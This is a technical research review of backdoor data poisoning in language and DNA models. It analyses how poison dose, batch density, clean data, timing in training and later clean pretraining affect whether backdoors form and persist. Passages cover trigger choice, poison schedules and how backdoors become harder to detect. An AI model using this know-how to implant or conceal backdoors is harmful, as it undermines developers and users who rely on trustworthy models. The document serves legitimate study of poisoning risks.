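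The optimizer could explain the difference. Adam divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size, so a gradient five times larger does not produce an update five times larger. In the extreme case, where update size does not depend on gradient size, ten poisoned steps move the weight five times as far as two. When poison is rare, gradients from clean examples mostly set the scale that Adam divides by, and the effect of the poison grows roughly in proportion to its amount. This would fit the observation that density matters only in heavily poisoned batches, but it is a guess that Souly and colleagues did not test.

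A good test would isolate the effect of the number of poisoned updates. It could split the same 1,024 fully poisoned sequences into one batch of 1,024, four of 256 or sixteen of 64, with the learning rate adjusted to keep the total movement of the weights comparable. Repeating the comparison with plain gradient descent would show whether Adam's rescaling is responsible for any difference. Separate runs could keep the poisoned batches fixed and put 5, 50 or 500 clean steps between them to test whether their spacing matters.

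*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) makes a similar argument about batch size. If 10 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and the batch size is 1, an epoch contains ten updates computed only from poisoned examples. With a batch size of 2, between five and ten updates include poisoned examples, and clean examples may dilute each of them. The study tested batch sizes from 1 to 32 on models that write summaries of code. Summary quality also fell as batches grew, so batch size changes more than the number of poisoned updates.

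Souly and colleagues' own fine-tuning runs count against a strict version of the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with batches of 32 and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With 100 poisoned examples, about 30 updates contain poison in a dataset of 1,000, and about 98 do in a dataset of 100,000. The extra poisoned updates made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. The curve they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times more data raises the requirement by only about three examples, although they warn that the curve's form depends on which mathematical operations they allowed the fitting program to use.

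Experiments that increase the amount of poison during training cannot isolate the effect of batch density. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, pretrained two models on DNA sequences and increased the poison on a fixed schedule. No trigger worked until poison made up about 0.35% of all samples seen so far, and the easiest trigger passed 80% activation at roughly 0.6% in both models. But the schedule simultaneously raised the total amount of poison, its share of the data and the rate at which it arrived, so any of them could explain the threshold.

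### Clean examples that make the poison work

*Homeopathic Learning* reports cases in which a backdoor forms only when clean data is mixed with the poisoned data. In the German experiment, the 8-billion-parameter student model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned number sequences alone. As the researchers added up to 100,000 clean sequences to the same 5,000, the share of German answers to prompts that mention Michael rose to 72%. It stayed at 0% for prompts without the name. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate for prompts that mention Michael was 0% when none or all of the examples were poisoned and peaked at about 59% when 30% were. A second set of runs gave only about 37% for the 30% mixture, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

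Adding clean data also makes training longer, which might have explained the result. But a model trained on the 5,000 poisoned sequences alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, still never answered in German. A run on 100,000 poisoned sequences with no clean ones reached at most 4%. These controls cover only the two ends of the curve, not the mixtures in between. The model also didn't need to see the same sequences repeatedly. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned sequences and a million clean ones gave 84%, in about the same number of steps as ten passes over a dataset a tenth of the size.

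An experiment with a digit classifier shows more clearly how clean data affects a backdoor. The researchers took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images and 2,000 clean ones. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The clean images were 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with no patch and the correct labels. When the researchers tested the patch on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

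The backdoor generalised about six times as often with the added data. Extra training cannot explain the rise, because every run in this experiment lasted 1,500 steps. With the added data, each poisoned image appeared about 8 times instead of about 38, and an average batch of 64 contained fewer than 3 poisoned images instead of about 13.

The patch worked almost every time on digits 0 to 4, with or without the added clean digits. But without them, the network also labelled 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7. It had learned to label those digits as 7 largely regardless of the patch. The clean digits contradicted that rule, so the patch was the only feature left to explain the label.

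The paper turns this into a regression model. Suppose the model can attribute a trait, such as answering in German, either to the task (continuing number sequences) or to the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data these always occur together, so the data cannot separate them, and a preference for small changes to the model favours the task, which is a much larger part of the prompt. Ordinary chat questions don't involve number sequences, so the trait never appears. Clean examples have the task without the trait, which forces the model to attribute it to the name. The expected share of the trait that shows up in chat when the name is present is

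$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of prompt without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the model resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and clean data of the same kind, the formula gives:

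| Clean examples | $L$ with 5,000 poisoned | $L$ with 500 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The first clean examples help a lot, but later ones hardly help at all, and the number of poisoned examples then sets the limit. If $q$ is 0, no amount of clean data helps. Consistent with this, replacing the clean number sequences with general instruction data gave 0% German.

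Measurements of the model's internal activations support this account. An instruction to answer in German shifts these activations in a particular direction, and the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had shifted them the same way. A student trained only on poisoned examples never answered in German, but its activations had shifted slightly in the German direction on every prompt (100 on the researchers' scale with the name, 51 without it). In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 on prompts with the name, and on other prompts the change was almost perpendicular to that direction.

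Other experiments in the paper give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on 600 archaic bird names gave Qwen3-8B a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to "Michael", and adding 20,000 modern bird names from other users raised that to 72%. The AI judge that scored these answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from another model that the judge had marked positive, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. In an experiment with examples of cheating at a grading script, replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the share of misaligned answers under the training prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

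### Batch size and poison per batch

The paper varied the batch size but not the order of the data, and its results do not support the idea that more poisoned updates are better. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number sequences for ten epochs at five batch sizes. The third column shows the number of updates that contain poison, which follows from random mixing.

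| Batch size | Poisoned examples per batch, on average | Updates with poison in them, roughly | Highest German rate in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 4,800 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 32 | 0.16 | 4,600 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | 4,300 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 3,700 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | 1.27 | 2,800 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

The smallest batches produced the most poisoned updates but no backdoor. Batch size also changes how noisy each update is and how many clean steps fall between poisoned ones, so this result doesn't refute the successive-steps hypothesis for Pythia. But it makes it unlikely that the hypothesis holds universally.

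The researchers suggest that a batch needs about one poisoned example on average, but their own data shows that this is not a firm limit. With 500 poisoned examples and a batch size of 128, adding clean data until batches averaged 0.32 poisoned examples brought the backdoor rate down to 2% or less. With 1,500, the model still reached 42% to 62% at every amount of clean data, including one that left 0.48 per batch. Results near the threshold are very noisy. Three separate sets of runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples at batch size 128 gave average peak rates of about 21%, 10% and 3%. In pretraining, the gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents, which in a run as long as Pythia's would mean one poisoned document every few hundred batches. The poisoned number sequences contain no German, so each one probably carries a much weaker signal than a document that shows the behaviour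 outright.

### Why more clean data usually makes no difference

The two sets of results can probably be reconciled, because Souly and colleagues never started from poison alone. In the Llama fine-tuning runs, they matched every poisoned example with a harmful question that had no trigger and a refusal for an answer. The hundredfold increase was in ordinary harmless instructions. In the regression model's terms, the useful contrast was already there, and the extra data was mostly unrelated. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs on the German backdoor, even the smallest dataset had more than 800 clean questions beside at most 180 poisoned ones. The Pythia model had already trained on 71,000 batches of ordinary text, and each poisoned sequence also had normal English before the trigger. All of these runs are probably on the flat part of the curve, where the number of poisoned examples determines whether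 the backdoor succeeds.

*SilentCall* found in one experiment that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a run learned the backdoor, while the benign examples determined whether the backdoor stayed hidden when the trigger was absent. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to implant the behaviour, but no more than the number of benign ones.

Clean data can also interfere with a backdoor when it contains the trigger. Koilakos and colleagues found that one of their three triggers never worked in one of their two DNA models. That model processes DNA in six-letter chunks, and the trigger's last chunk was among the most common in the training data. Normal DNA had followed that chunk so often in training that the poisoned examples could not override the association. A rare trigger avoids this, which is one reason researchers use nonsense phrases.

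It is unknown whether the contrasting clean examples have to appear alongside the poison. The regression model does not account for order, and every mixture in *Homeopathic Learning* was spread through the whole run. One could test this by training on all the clean number sequences first and the poison afterwards, or the reverse, and checking whether the backdoor still forms. The Pythia results hint that the contrast can come earlier, since those models learned the German backdoor from a handful of fully poisoned batches without losing clean accuracy. But near-trigger accuracy fell, so the earlier text had not taught them to distinguish the trigger precisely from similar phrases. The same experiments also varied how far into pretraining the poison appeared.

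## Poison placed early, late or throughout training

Moving poisoned examples to a different point in a training run also changes several other things, and most comparisons of early and late poison don't control for at least two of them. In the best-controlled test, a language model learned a backdoor in about the same number of batches at every point in pretraining that the researchers tried. The large effects of position were found in fine-tuning, where the learning rate, the amount of clean training afterwards and how the poison was packed into batches probably explain a good part of them.

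### What changes together with position

Suppose a run has $T$ steps, and an attacker fills $S$ consecutive steps with poison after $s$ clean ones. The model then trains on $T - S - s$ clean batches after the poison. Placing the poison later in a run of fixed length therefore means more clean data before it and less after it. An experimenter who wants to change only one of these amounts has to change the length of the run.

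The poison's position in training also determines the learning rate at which the model sees it, unless the schedule is constant. The last factor is the model's readiness to learn, meaning how much of the backdoor a given poisoned batch teaches at a given learning rate. Readiness depends on the current weights and optimizer state, which earlier training produced, so no experiment can move the poison and guarantee that readiness stays fixed. Experiments can still measure readiness by fixing the learning rate and the later training, then checking whether the backdoor forms at the same speed when the poison moves.

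Souly and colleagues made five comparisons relevant to when poison appears in training. The table shows what each one holds fixed, and includes density because it matters for one of them.

| Comparison | Clean data before | Clean data after | Learning rate | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia at three checkpoints, one learning rate | varies | none | fixed | fixed |
| Pythia at three checkpoints, original schedule | varies | none | varies | fixed |
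| Llama, start against end, constant learning rate | varies | varies | fixed | fixed |
| Llama, start against end, falling learning rate | varies | varies | varies | fixed |
| Llama, spread out against grouped, constant learning rate | varies | varies | fixed | varies |

### Ten poisoned batches at three points in pretraining

The Pythia comparisons used the same model and German-switching backdoor as the density tests. Souly and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000-step run, roughly a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end. By those steps, the model had trained on about 36, 73 and 145 million sequences of ordinary text. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on ten batches in which all 1,024 sequences were poisoned, with three random seeds.

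In the first comparison, all three checkpoints had the same learning rate, the low value that the original schedule reaches at step 142,000. Each reached a strong attack success rate (ASR) after four batches. The poison density was also the same and no clean batches followed the poison, so the checkpoints differed only in how much clean training came before it. Four times as much clean training made no visible difference to the ASR. For this backdoor, at least, the model seems to have been about equally easy to poison at all three points.

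They then repeated the test, giving each checkpoint the learning rate it would have had in the original run. These rates differ almost ninefold between the first and last checkpoints. The backdoor again took roughly the same number of batches, although the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

This is odd, because the learning rate strongly affected the number of poisoned examples needed when fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo. The Pythia test may be too coarse to show such an effect. Its smallest dose is a whole batch of 1,024 poisoned sequences, so a model that needed 1,100 sequences and one that needed 1,900 would both appear to need two batches. Large steps on batches containing only poison might also easily overshoot, which would explain the noise.

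The test's earliest checkpoint came a quarter of the way through the run, so the results don't cover the first few thousand steps, when a language model changes fastest. They also come from batches that contain only poison, so the test would probably have missed an effect of readiness that appears only with weak signals, such as single poisoned documents scattered among ordinary text.

Near-trigger accuracy fell during the poisoned batches but recovered quickly when clean pretraining resumed. Souly and colleagues see this as an advantage for an attacker who poisons early, because later training makes the backdoor harder to detect. However, they measured the recovery at the last checkpoint, with only about a thousand steps of the original schedule left. The advantage for early poison is therefore an extrapolation, and early poison also has to survive a much longer clean run.

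### The curve fitted to the checkpoint results

Souly and colleagues used the same formula-fitting program as for their fine-tuning runs to describe how the ASR grows with poison in the Pythia experiments. It gave

$$\text{ASR}(n) = 0.0047^{\,(0.37^{\,n})}$$

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the attack success rate (ASR) is about 0.5%. Each unit of poison multiplies the exponent by 0.37, which raises the ASR towards 100%.

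| $n$ | Exponent | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.90 |

The paper describes $n$ as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula only makes sense if $n$ counts batches. If $n$ counted sequences, four poisoned sequences would be enough for a 90% ASR, and the model would have learned the backdoor long before the end of its first poisoned batch. With $n$ in batches, the curve reaches 0.90 at $n = 4$, or 4,096 sequences, which matches the reported results.

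The formula has no term for the amount of clean data, and Souly and colleagues conclude that the ASR in pretraining does not depend on dataset size. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the checkpoints provide only three values for the amount of clean data, all from one model. Under the selection rules, the chosen formula should also include all three quantities (ASR, poison and dataset size), but the Pythia formula includes only two. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. The curve is a convenient summary of how quickly dense poison works on this model, and it probably shouldn't be used for anything else.

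### Poison at the start, at the end or spread out in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger follows them. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples and their matching refusals in a single shuffled block, either before or after the harmless instructions, and compared this with shuffling all the data together. They used datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, trained for one pass in batches of 32, and took the median of five runs for each setting.

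With a constant learning rate, shuffled poison worked best. Poison at the end was similarly effective when there were about 100 poisoned examples or more. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective by the end of training. When the researchers continued clean fine-tuning for longer, the ASR fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 harmless examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen at the start. (The caption puts this at 32,000 steps, but with a batch size of 32 it should be about 3,100.)

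Shuffling may work better mainly because it spreads the poison over more batches, rather than because of where the poison falls in training. Half of the examples in the block are poisoned, so 100 poisoned examples are spread over about six batches. Shuffled through a dataset of 10,000, the same 100 land in about 86 batches, so the model gets about 14 times as many updates that contain poison. In the Pythia experiments, it took more poisoned sequences to implant the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, and the same could be true here. Comparing poison at the start with poison at the end avoids this problem, because both use the same block.

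When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, shuffled poison gave similar results to before, but poison at the end became ineffective even with 100 examples. Souly and colleagues attribute this to the small learning rate at the end of training, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. A dataset of 10,000 examples gives about 312 steps. A block of 200 examples takes up the last six, when the learning rate averages about 1% of its starting value. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the same block takes up the last fifth of the run, and the average is only 10%.

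Whether late poison works in fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate schedule. The learning rate probably matters less at the end of pretraining, because schedules like Pythia's stop at a tenth of the peak instead of zero. If an experiment finds that late poison fails under a falling learning rate, or that early poison seems to do well because the rate is still high, the result mostly reflects the schedule.

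### Why 20 examples worked at the start but not at the end

Under the constant learning rate, poison at the end of fine-tuning did poorly with fewer than 100 examples. Souly and colleagues found that 20 examples were enough to poison the model when placed at the start but not at the end, and they could not explain why. One would expect the reverse, since no clean training follows poison placed at the end.

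The two runs contain the same examples and differ only in whether the harmless fine-tuning comes before or after the poison. If harmless fine-tuning completely erased the backdoor, poison at the start would fail. If it had no effect on later learning, poison at the end would succeed. They conclude that it must make a backdoor harder to learn from 20 examples, without fully removing one the model has already learned from 20. They guess that harmless fine-tuning adjusts the weights in some way that makes the behaviour harder to learn, but offer no other explanation. They call this a path dependence and say it needs more research.

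This is hard to reconcile with a caption for the same experiments, which describes poison at the start as "mostly ineffective". The two statements could both be true if "sufficient" means that 20 examples leave a measurable backdoor and "ineffective" means that the ASR is too low for a useful attack. The remark that harmless training "does not completely remove" the backdoor fits this reading. But the paper doesn't explain how the two statements fit together, and the result isn't good evidence that early poison is the better attack.

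The argument also leaves out a difference in the optimizer's state between the runs. With 20 poisoned examples, the block contains 40 examples and fills little more than one batch. If the fine-tuning used Adam or one of its variants, as most fine-tuning does, the position of that batch matters a lot. At the start of a run, Adam's running averages are empty and it corrects for this, so the first update moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate. At the end, the running average consists mostly of gradients from harmless examples, and the last update uses only about a tenth of the poisoned batch's gradient. A block of six batches is affected less, because almost half of the running average comes from the block by its last update. Placing the block at the end would therefore weaken the effect of 20 examples much more than that of 100, which matches the experiment's results.

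The optimizer probably isn't the whole explanation. When the poison came at the end, fewer poisoned examples were needed with a dataset of 1,000 examples than with one of 10,000. Adam's running average of gradients depends mostly on the last few dozen steps, so it should be similar after either amount of harmless training. The difference therefore supports the view that the harmless training changes the weights. One could separate the two effects by clearing the optimizer's state just before the final block and checking whether 20 poisoned examples are then enough.

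As Souly and colleagues point out, the Pythia test also places the poison at the end, and a fourfold difference in the amount of earlier clean data had no effect there. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Llama result. A difference in how readily a model learns the backdoor may decide the outcome with 20 poisoned sequences but not with 4,000. The clean data also played a different role in each test. Llama started as a finished assistant, so the harmless instructions were a new kind of data that could change it quickly, whereas Pythia had already trained on 35,000 batches of the same kind of text before the earliest test. Harwani and Zheng found that early data can make later data harder to learn, which suggests that clean data could hinder later poisoning, but the effect almost vanished in wide networks.

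### A DNA study in which the poison grows with time

In the two DNA models that Koilakos and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, no trigger worked until about 0.35% of the samples the model had seen were poisoned. Because of how the researchers scheduled the poison, a threshold like this corresponds to a point in training as well as a dose.

The smaller of the two models is a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, a language model for DNA. Its schedule starts with very little poison and adds more and more. If $N$ is the total number of poisoned samples and $f$ is the fraction of the run completed, the model has trained on $Nf^2$ poisoned samples so far. If the whole run has $M$ samples, it has trained on $Mf$ samples in total. The cumulative share is therefore

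$$\frac{N f^2}{M f} = \frac{N}{M}\, f$$

which is the final share of poison multiplied by the fraction of the run completed. The horizontal axis of a graph of activation against cumulative poison could just as well be labelled "percentage of training completed".

Several other quantities also change along that axis. The table applies the model's real settings (10,000 steps, 288 sequences per batch and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak) to a run that ends with 1% poison. The 1% is assumed for illustration.

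| Fraction of run completed | Cumulative poison | Poisoned sequences so far | Poisoned sequences per batch | Learning rate, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20% | 1,152 | 1.2 | 92% |
| 35% | 0.35% | 3,528 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 10,368 | 3.5 | 42% |
| 80% | 0.80% | 18,432 | 4.6 | 19% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 28,800 | 5.8 | 10% |

A single schedule therefore can't show whether a backdoor appears at 0.35% because of the dose or because the model has by then trained long enough to learn it. Spreading the same 28,800 poisoned sequences evenly would help to separate the two explanations, and would keep the cumulative share at 1% throughout. If the count matters, the backdoor should appear 12% of the way through training, when the model has seen 3,528 poisoned sequences. If the length of training matters, it should still appear about 35% of the way through. Koilakos and colleagues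 built an even placement mode into the training code for both models but report no results from it. They designed their runs to be identical outside the poisoned slots, so the comparison would have been unusually clean.

In their other model, the 800-million-parameter GENERator, the share of poisoned sequences rose slowly at first, then faster, reaching 2% at the last steps, for a total of about 27,000 poisoned sequences. Although the two models used different schedules, the easiest trigger passed 80% activation at nearly the same cumulative share of poison in both. This suggests that the dose matters more than the timing, but the evidence is weak because both schedules put little poison at the beginning, and the models also differ in size, training data and how they split up DNA.

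The comparisons between triggers are more reliable than the thresholds. In the Evo 2 runs, a binding-site motif needed about 0.6% cumulative poison to pass 80% activation, and a sequence that never occurs in the training data needed about 0.69%. Both triggers followed the same schedule, so the position of the poison can't explain the difference.

Koilakos and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule concentrates the poison near the end, when little clean training is left to dilute it. They therefore call their thresholds lower bounds and expect that an even or front-loaded schedule would need more poison. They may well be right, but they do not account for the learning rate. Most of the poison in the table arrives after the learning rate has fallen below half of its peak, which should make the poison less effective. This could offset the reduced dilution, so it is not clear that the thresholds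 are lower bounds.

### When image classifiers learn a backdoor

Direct tests of early against late poison are hard to find for ordinary image classifiers, probably because each poisoned image reappears in every epoch. Some studies do record when the backdoor appears. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) added between 2,000 and 8,000 poisoned images to ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a simple baseline attack, the classifier learned the backdoor only after about 70 epochs, when it had begun to overfit the training images. Stopping training at that point left almost no backdoor. With the study's own attack, which targets every class at once, the classifier learned the backdoor gradually throughout training.

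For the baseline, dozens of passes over the poisoned images had little visible effect, and then the model learned them quickly. It might have needed that many exposures, or it might have become able to memorise odd images only late in training. More poison seems to have made the model learn them earlier, because the baseline's success rose suddenly when the number of poisoned images reached 8,000. This favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

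*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of image triggers, found that classifiers trained from scratch are easier to backdoor than pretrained ones. Clean training before the poison appears may therefore make a backdoor harder to learn. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poison's position, because adapting a pretrained classifier often also involves a lower learning rate and fewer steps.

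### New facts introduced at different stages of pretraining

Studies of ordinary knowledge vary the timing more directly, and they give less clear support than the Pythia test for the idea that a model's readiness to learn stays the same throughout training. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) took checkpoints from different stages of OLMo, a family of open language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them on new knowledge. Models from the final stage learned less of it and forgot more of what they already knew. Models from early stages learned well and forgot little, but were weaker language models overall. The study recommends a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining as the best starting point for adding knowledge.

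*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) injected facts into the 1-billion-parameter OLMo after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, and measured how fast the model forgot them. When the researchers had repeated the same text, the decay constant for recalling it was 0.24 at both the middle and late checkpoints. On two harder tests of the same facts, the constant fell slightly in one (from 0.22 to 0.20) and rose in the other (from 0.19 to 0.24). Tripling the amount of earlier training therefore had no consistent effect on forgetting. At the early checkpoint, most of the fits were unusable because the model's behaviour was too unstable.

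These results are compatible with the Pythia test. A new fact about a familiar subject competes with what the model has already learned about it, and a late checkpoint has learned more. A nonsense trigger has no earlier associations to compete with, so it need not be harder to learn at later checkpoints. The DNA study weakly supports this explanation, since the one trigger that failed ended in a chunk that the model had already seen about 31 million times. If the explanation is right, position would matter more for backdoors with common words as triggers. Nobody seems to have tested this by placing such a trigger at different points in a run.

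### Safety data introduced at different stages

Developers have also begun to test when in pretraining to introduce data meant to make a model safer. As in poisoning experiments, they use a small part of the corpus to teach a specific behaviour and then check whether it lasts.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. This data consisted of harmful web text rewritten with warnings, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and harmful text with a special tag inserted at random points. Before the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text that a filter had marked as safe.

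With ordinary text generation, the safest models before any post-training were those that started training on the safety data after 20% or 60% of the tokens. The model that never trained on it was the least safe. After further training on grade-school mathematics problems, which contain nothing about safety, introducing the safety data after about 20% of the tokens gave the best results.

Another way of generating text worked best with the earliest start. It keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to produce the harmful-content tag next. This relies on a learned association between a special token and a kind of content, so it is the closest thing in the study to a backdoor trigger. Starting at the beginning also made safe and harmful text easiest to tell apart in the models' internal activations, especially when the data included the tag.

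An earlier start also means more safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. The model that began at 0% trained with safety data in the mixture for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that began at 60% for only 240 billion. They argue that timing must matter beyond quantity because more safety data did not consistently give safer models. This is a fair argument for the results with ordinary generation, where the model with the most safety data was not the safest. It doesn't apply to the tag, which worked best in the model that had seen the most tagged text. We would see the same pattern in a backdoor if its strength depended only on the number of poisoned examples.

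None of the runs stopped the safety data before the end of pretraining, so the study compares starting points and provides little evidence about whether later training would erase the effects of early data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It added synthetic text related to AI alignment throughout pretraining, only during the last 9%, or only during the final 1%. The two late versions used the same 500 million tokens, which makes them a better comparison than most, but the synthetic text was about nine times denser in the 1% version. At the end of pretraining, late insertion had the larger effect.

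The advantage became less clear after post-training. Models that had seen the aligned text throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that had seen it only in the final 1% of training. The difference is small, but it is consistent with late data having a strong immediate effect and data spread through the run having a more lasting one. In the Llama experiments, spread-out poison also persisted better than poison placed in a block at the start.

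*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the effect of mixing some of the post-training data into the pretraining of small models with 135 million parameters. The models then went through post-training and further fine-tuning on a different task. In all four training pipelines, models with early exposure retained more of the post-training data after the last round and did better on the final task. By analogy, an early dose of poison might make a later dose last longer, but this is speculation, and the extra exposure, rather than its timing, could explain some of the benefit.

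When an attacker posts poisoned documents on the web, their position in the training run may depend on the developer's recipe as much as on how the data is shuffled. Many recipes now follow the main part of pretraining with a midtraining phase that gives more weight to high-quality text. A poisoned document that passes the quality filter for that phase would appear late in the run and among a smaller amount of clean data than usual. Hu and colleagues, who placed their poison only at random positions in a single corpus, say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently in such a phase.

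## What later clean pretraining does to a backdoor

After poison stops appearing in a training run, the backdoor usually weakens, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Nobody knows whether a backdoor would survive clean training for most of a pretraining run, because the longest clean stretches that researchers have tested cover about 2% of one. Studies of how models forget ordinary text give some further evidence, but a trigger is only partly like a memorised passage.

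### Following a backdoor after the poison stops

Researchers can track how a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) changes during clean training by testing it at intervals rather than only at the end. If the ASR is 40% after 1,000 clean steps, it may have dropped to 40% within 50 steps and stayed there, or it may have held near 100% for 900 steps and then started to collapse. The backdoor would probably still work after another 1,000 steps in the first case, but probably not in the second.

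The starting ASR can also be misleading because it can't go above 100%. Suppose one backdoor works on 99% of triggered inputs and another on 99.99%. They would look almost the same on 200 test prompts, but their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 4.6 and 9.2. If clean training lowered both by 5, the ASRs would fall to 40% and 98.5%. Recording the probability that the model gives to the backdoor's output, as well as the ASR, would reveal this difference before the decay began.

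### Three mixtures that decayed differently

Souly and colleagues poisoned the half-trained Pythia model with three combinations of poisoning density and frequency until the attack success rate of the backdoor, which makes the model switch to German, settled near 100%. They then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

The ASR declined slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. Two of the curves crossed, as one backdoor weakened faster than the other at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers write that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property", meaning that no single number can rank these backdoors.

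The decay curves of two backdoors can cross if parts of a backdoor fade at different speeds. This should happen in a large network, because how fast a change to the weights fades depends on the curvature of the clean loss, which differs between directions in weight space. Suppose half of backdoor A fades by 1% per clean step and the other half by 0.01%, while all of backdoor B fades by 0.05%. After 300 steps, 51% of A and 86% of B remain. After 3,000 steps, 37% of A and 22% of B remain.

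If density and frequency affect how much of the backdoor ends up in the fast-fading directions, they would produce curves like the ones observed. This is a guess, and simpler explanations are possible. Denser batches need more poisoned sequences to implant the backdoor, so the three models had probably seen different poison counts when clean training began. They could also have had different margins even though they all scored near 100%.

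### The last thousand steps of a run

In their other persistence test, Souly and colleagues took the checkpoint at step 142,000, trained it on five fully poisoned batches (5,120 sequences), then ran the remaining 995 steps of the original schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowers the rate by the same number of percentage points, so the 900 steps from 100 to 1,000 lower it only as much as the 9 steps from 1 to 10.

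A backdoor whose parts fade at different speeds can also produce this shape. The table shows a hypothetical backdoor with four equal parts that fade by 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per clean step.

| Clean steps | 10% part | 1% part | 0.1% part | 0.01% part | Average left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% | 32% |
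| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 9% |

The average falls by about 24 points with each row, although every part decays exponentially. If real backdoors work this way, the durable part remains after the early drop, and the early rate of decay doesn't reliably predict the later rate.

Souly and colleagues conclude that a very small amount of poison, five batches out of 143,000, can produce "a somewhat successful attack". Although that share is small, the five batches contained about 20 times as many poisoned sequences as the 250 documents in their best-known result. They also came just before the end of the run, which left little later training to weaken the backdoor.

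Near-trigger accuracy recovered to nearly 100% early in these 995 steps, while the ASR declined more slowly. A likely reason is that ordinary text contains many unusual names and Latin-looking phrases followed by normal English. These examples correct the model's response to similar phrases, but clean text never contains the exact trigger, so it doesn't directly correct the response to it.

Early poison can therefore be harder to notice. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by accident, but might type one of the many phrases that activate an imprecise backdoor. After some clean training, only the exact phrase works. Clean training probably makes detection harder in this way only when the poison is very dense, because the backdoors from the three mixtures, whose batches also contained clean sequences, were already precise. Ordinary capability tests wouldn't help the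 tester either, since the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks after the 995 clean steps.

### Extrapolating to a full run

The clean stretches in these two tests are short. The 995 steps are 0.7% of Pythia's 143,000, and 1,700 to 3,000 steps are 1.2% to 2.1%. A backdoor implanted at step 35,000 would have to survive 108,000 clean steps, about 109 times as many as in the end-of-run test. The learning rate also falls over the run, so its sum over the steps after 35,000 is about 460 times its sum over the final 995.

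Even if a backdoor's decay looks logarithmic for 1,000 steps, this says little about step 108,000. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ASR is 100% after one clean step and 60% after 1,000. A logarithmic curve through those points is

$$\text{ASR}(t) = 100 - 13.3\,\log_{10} t$$

with $t$ in clean steps and the ASR in percent. The table compares it with other curves that a researcher could hardly tell apart, or could get from a slightly different reading. All the numbers are invented.

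| Assumed decay | 30 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 108,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 80% | 60% | 47% | 33% |
| Power law | 78% | 60% | 51% | 42% |
| Logarithmic, then level at 55% | 80% | 60% | 55% | 55% |
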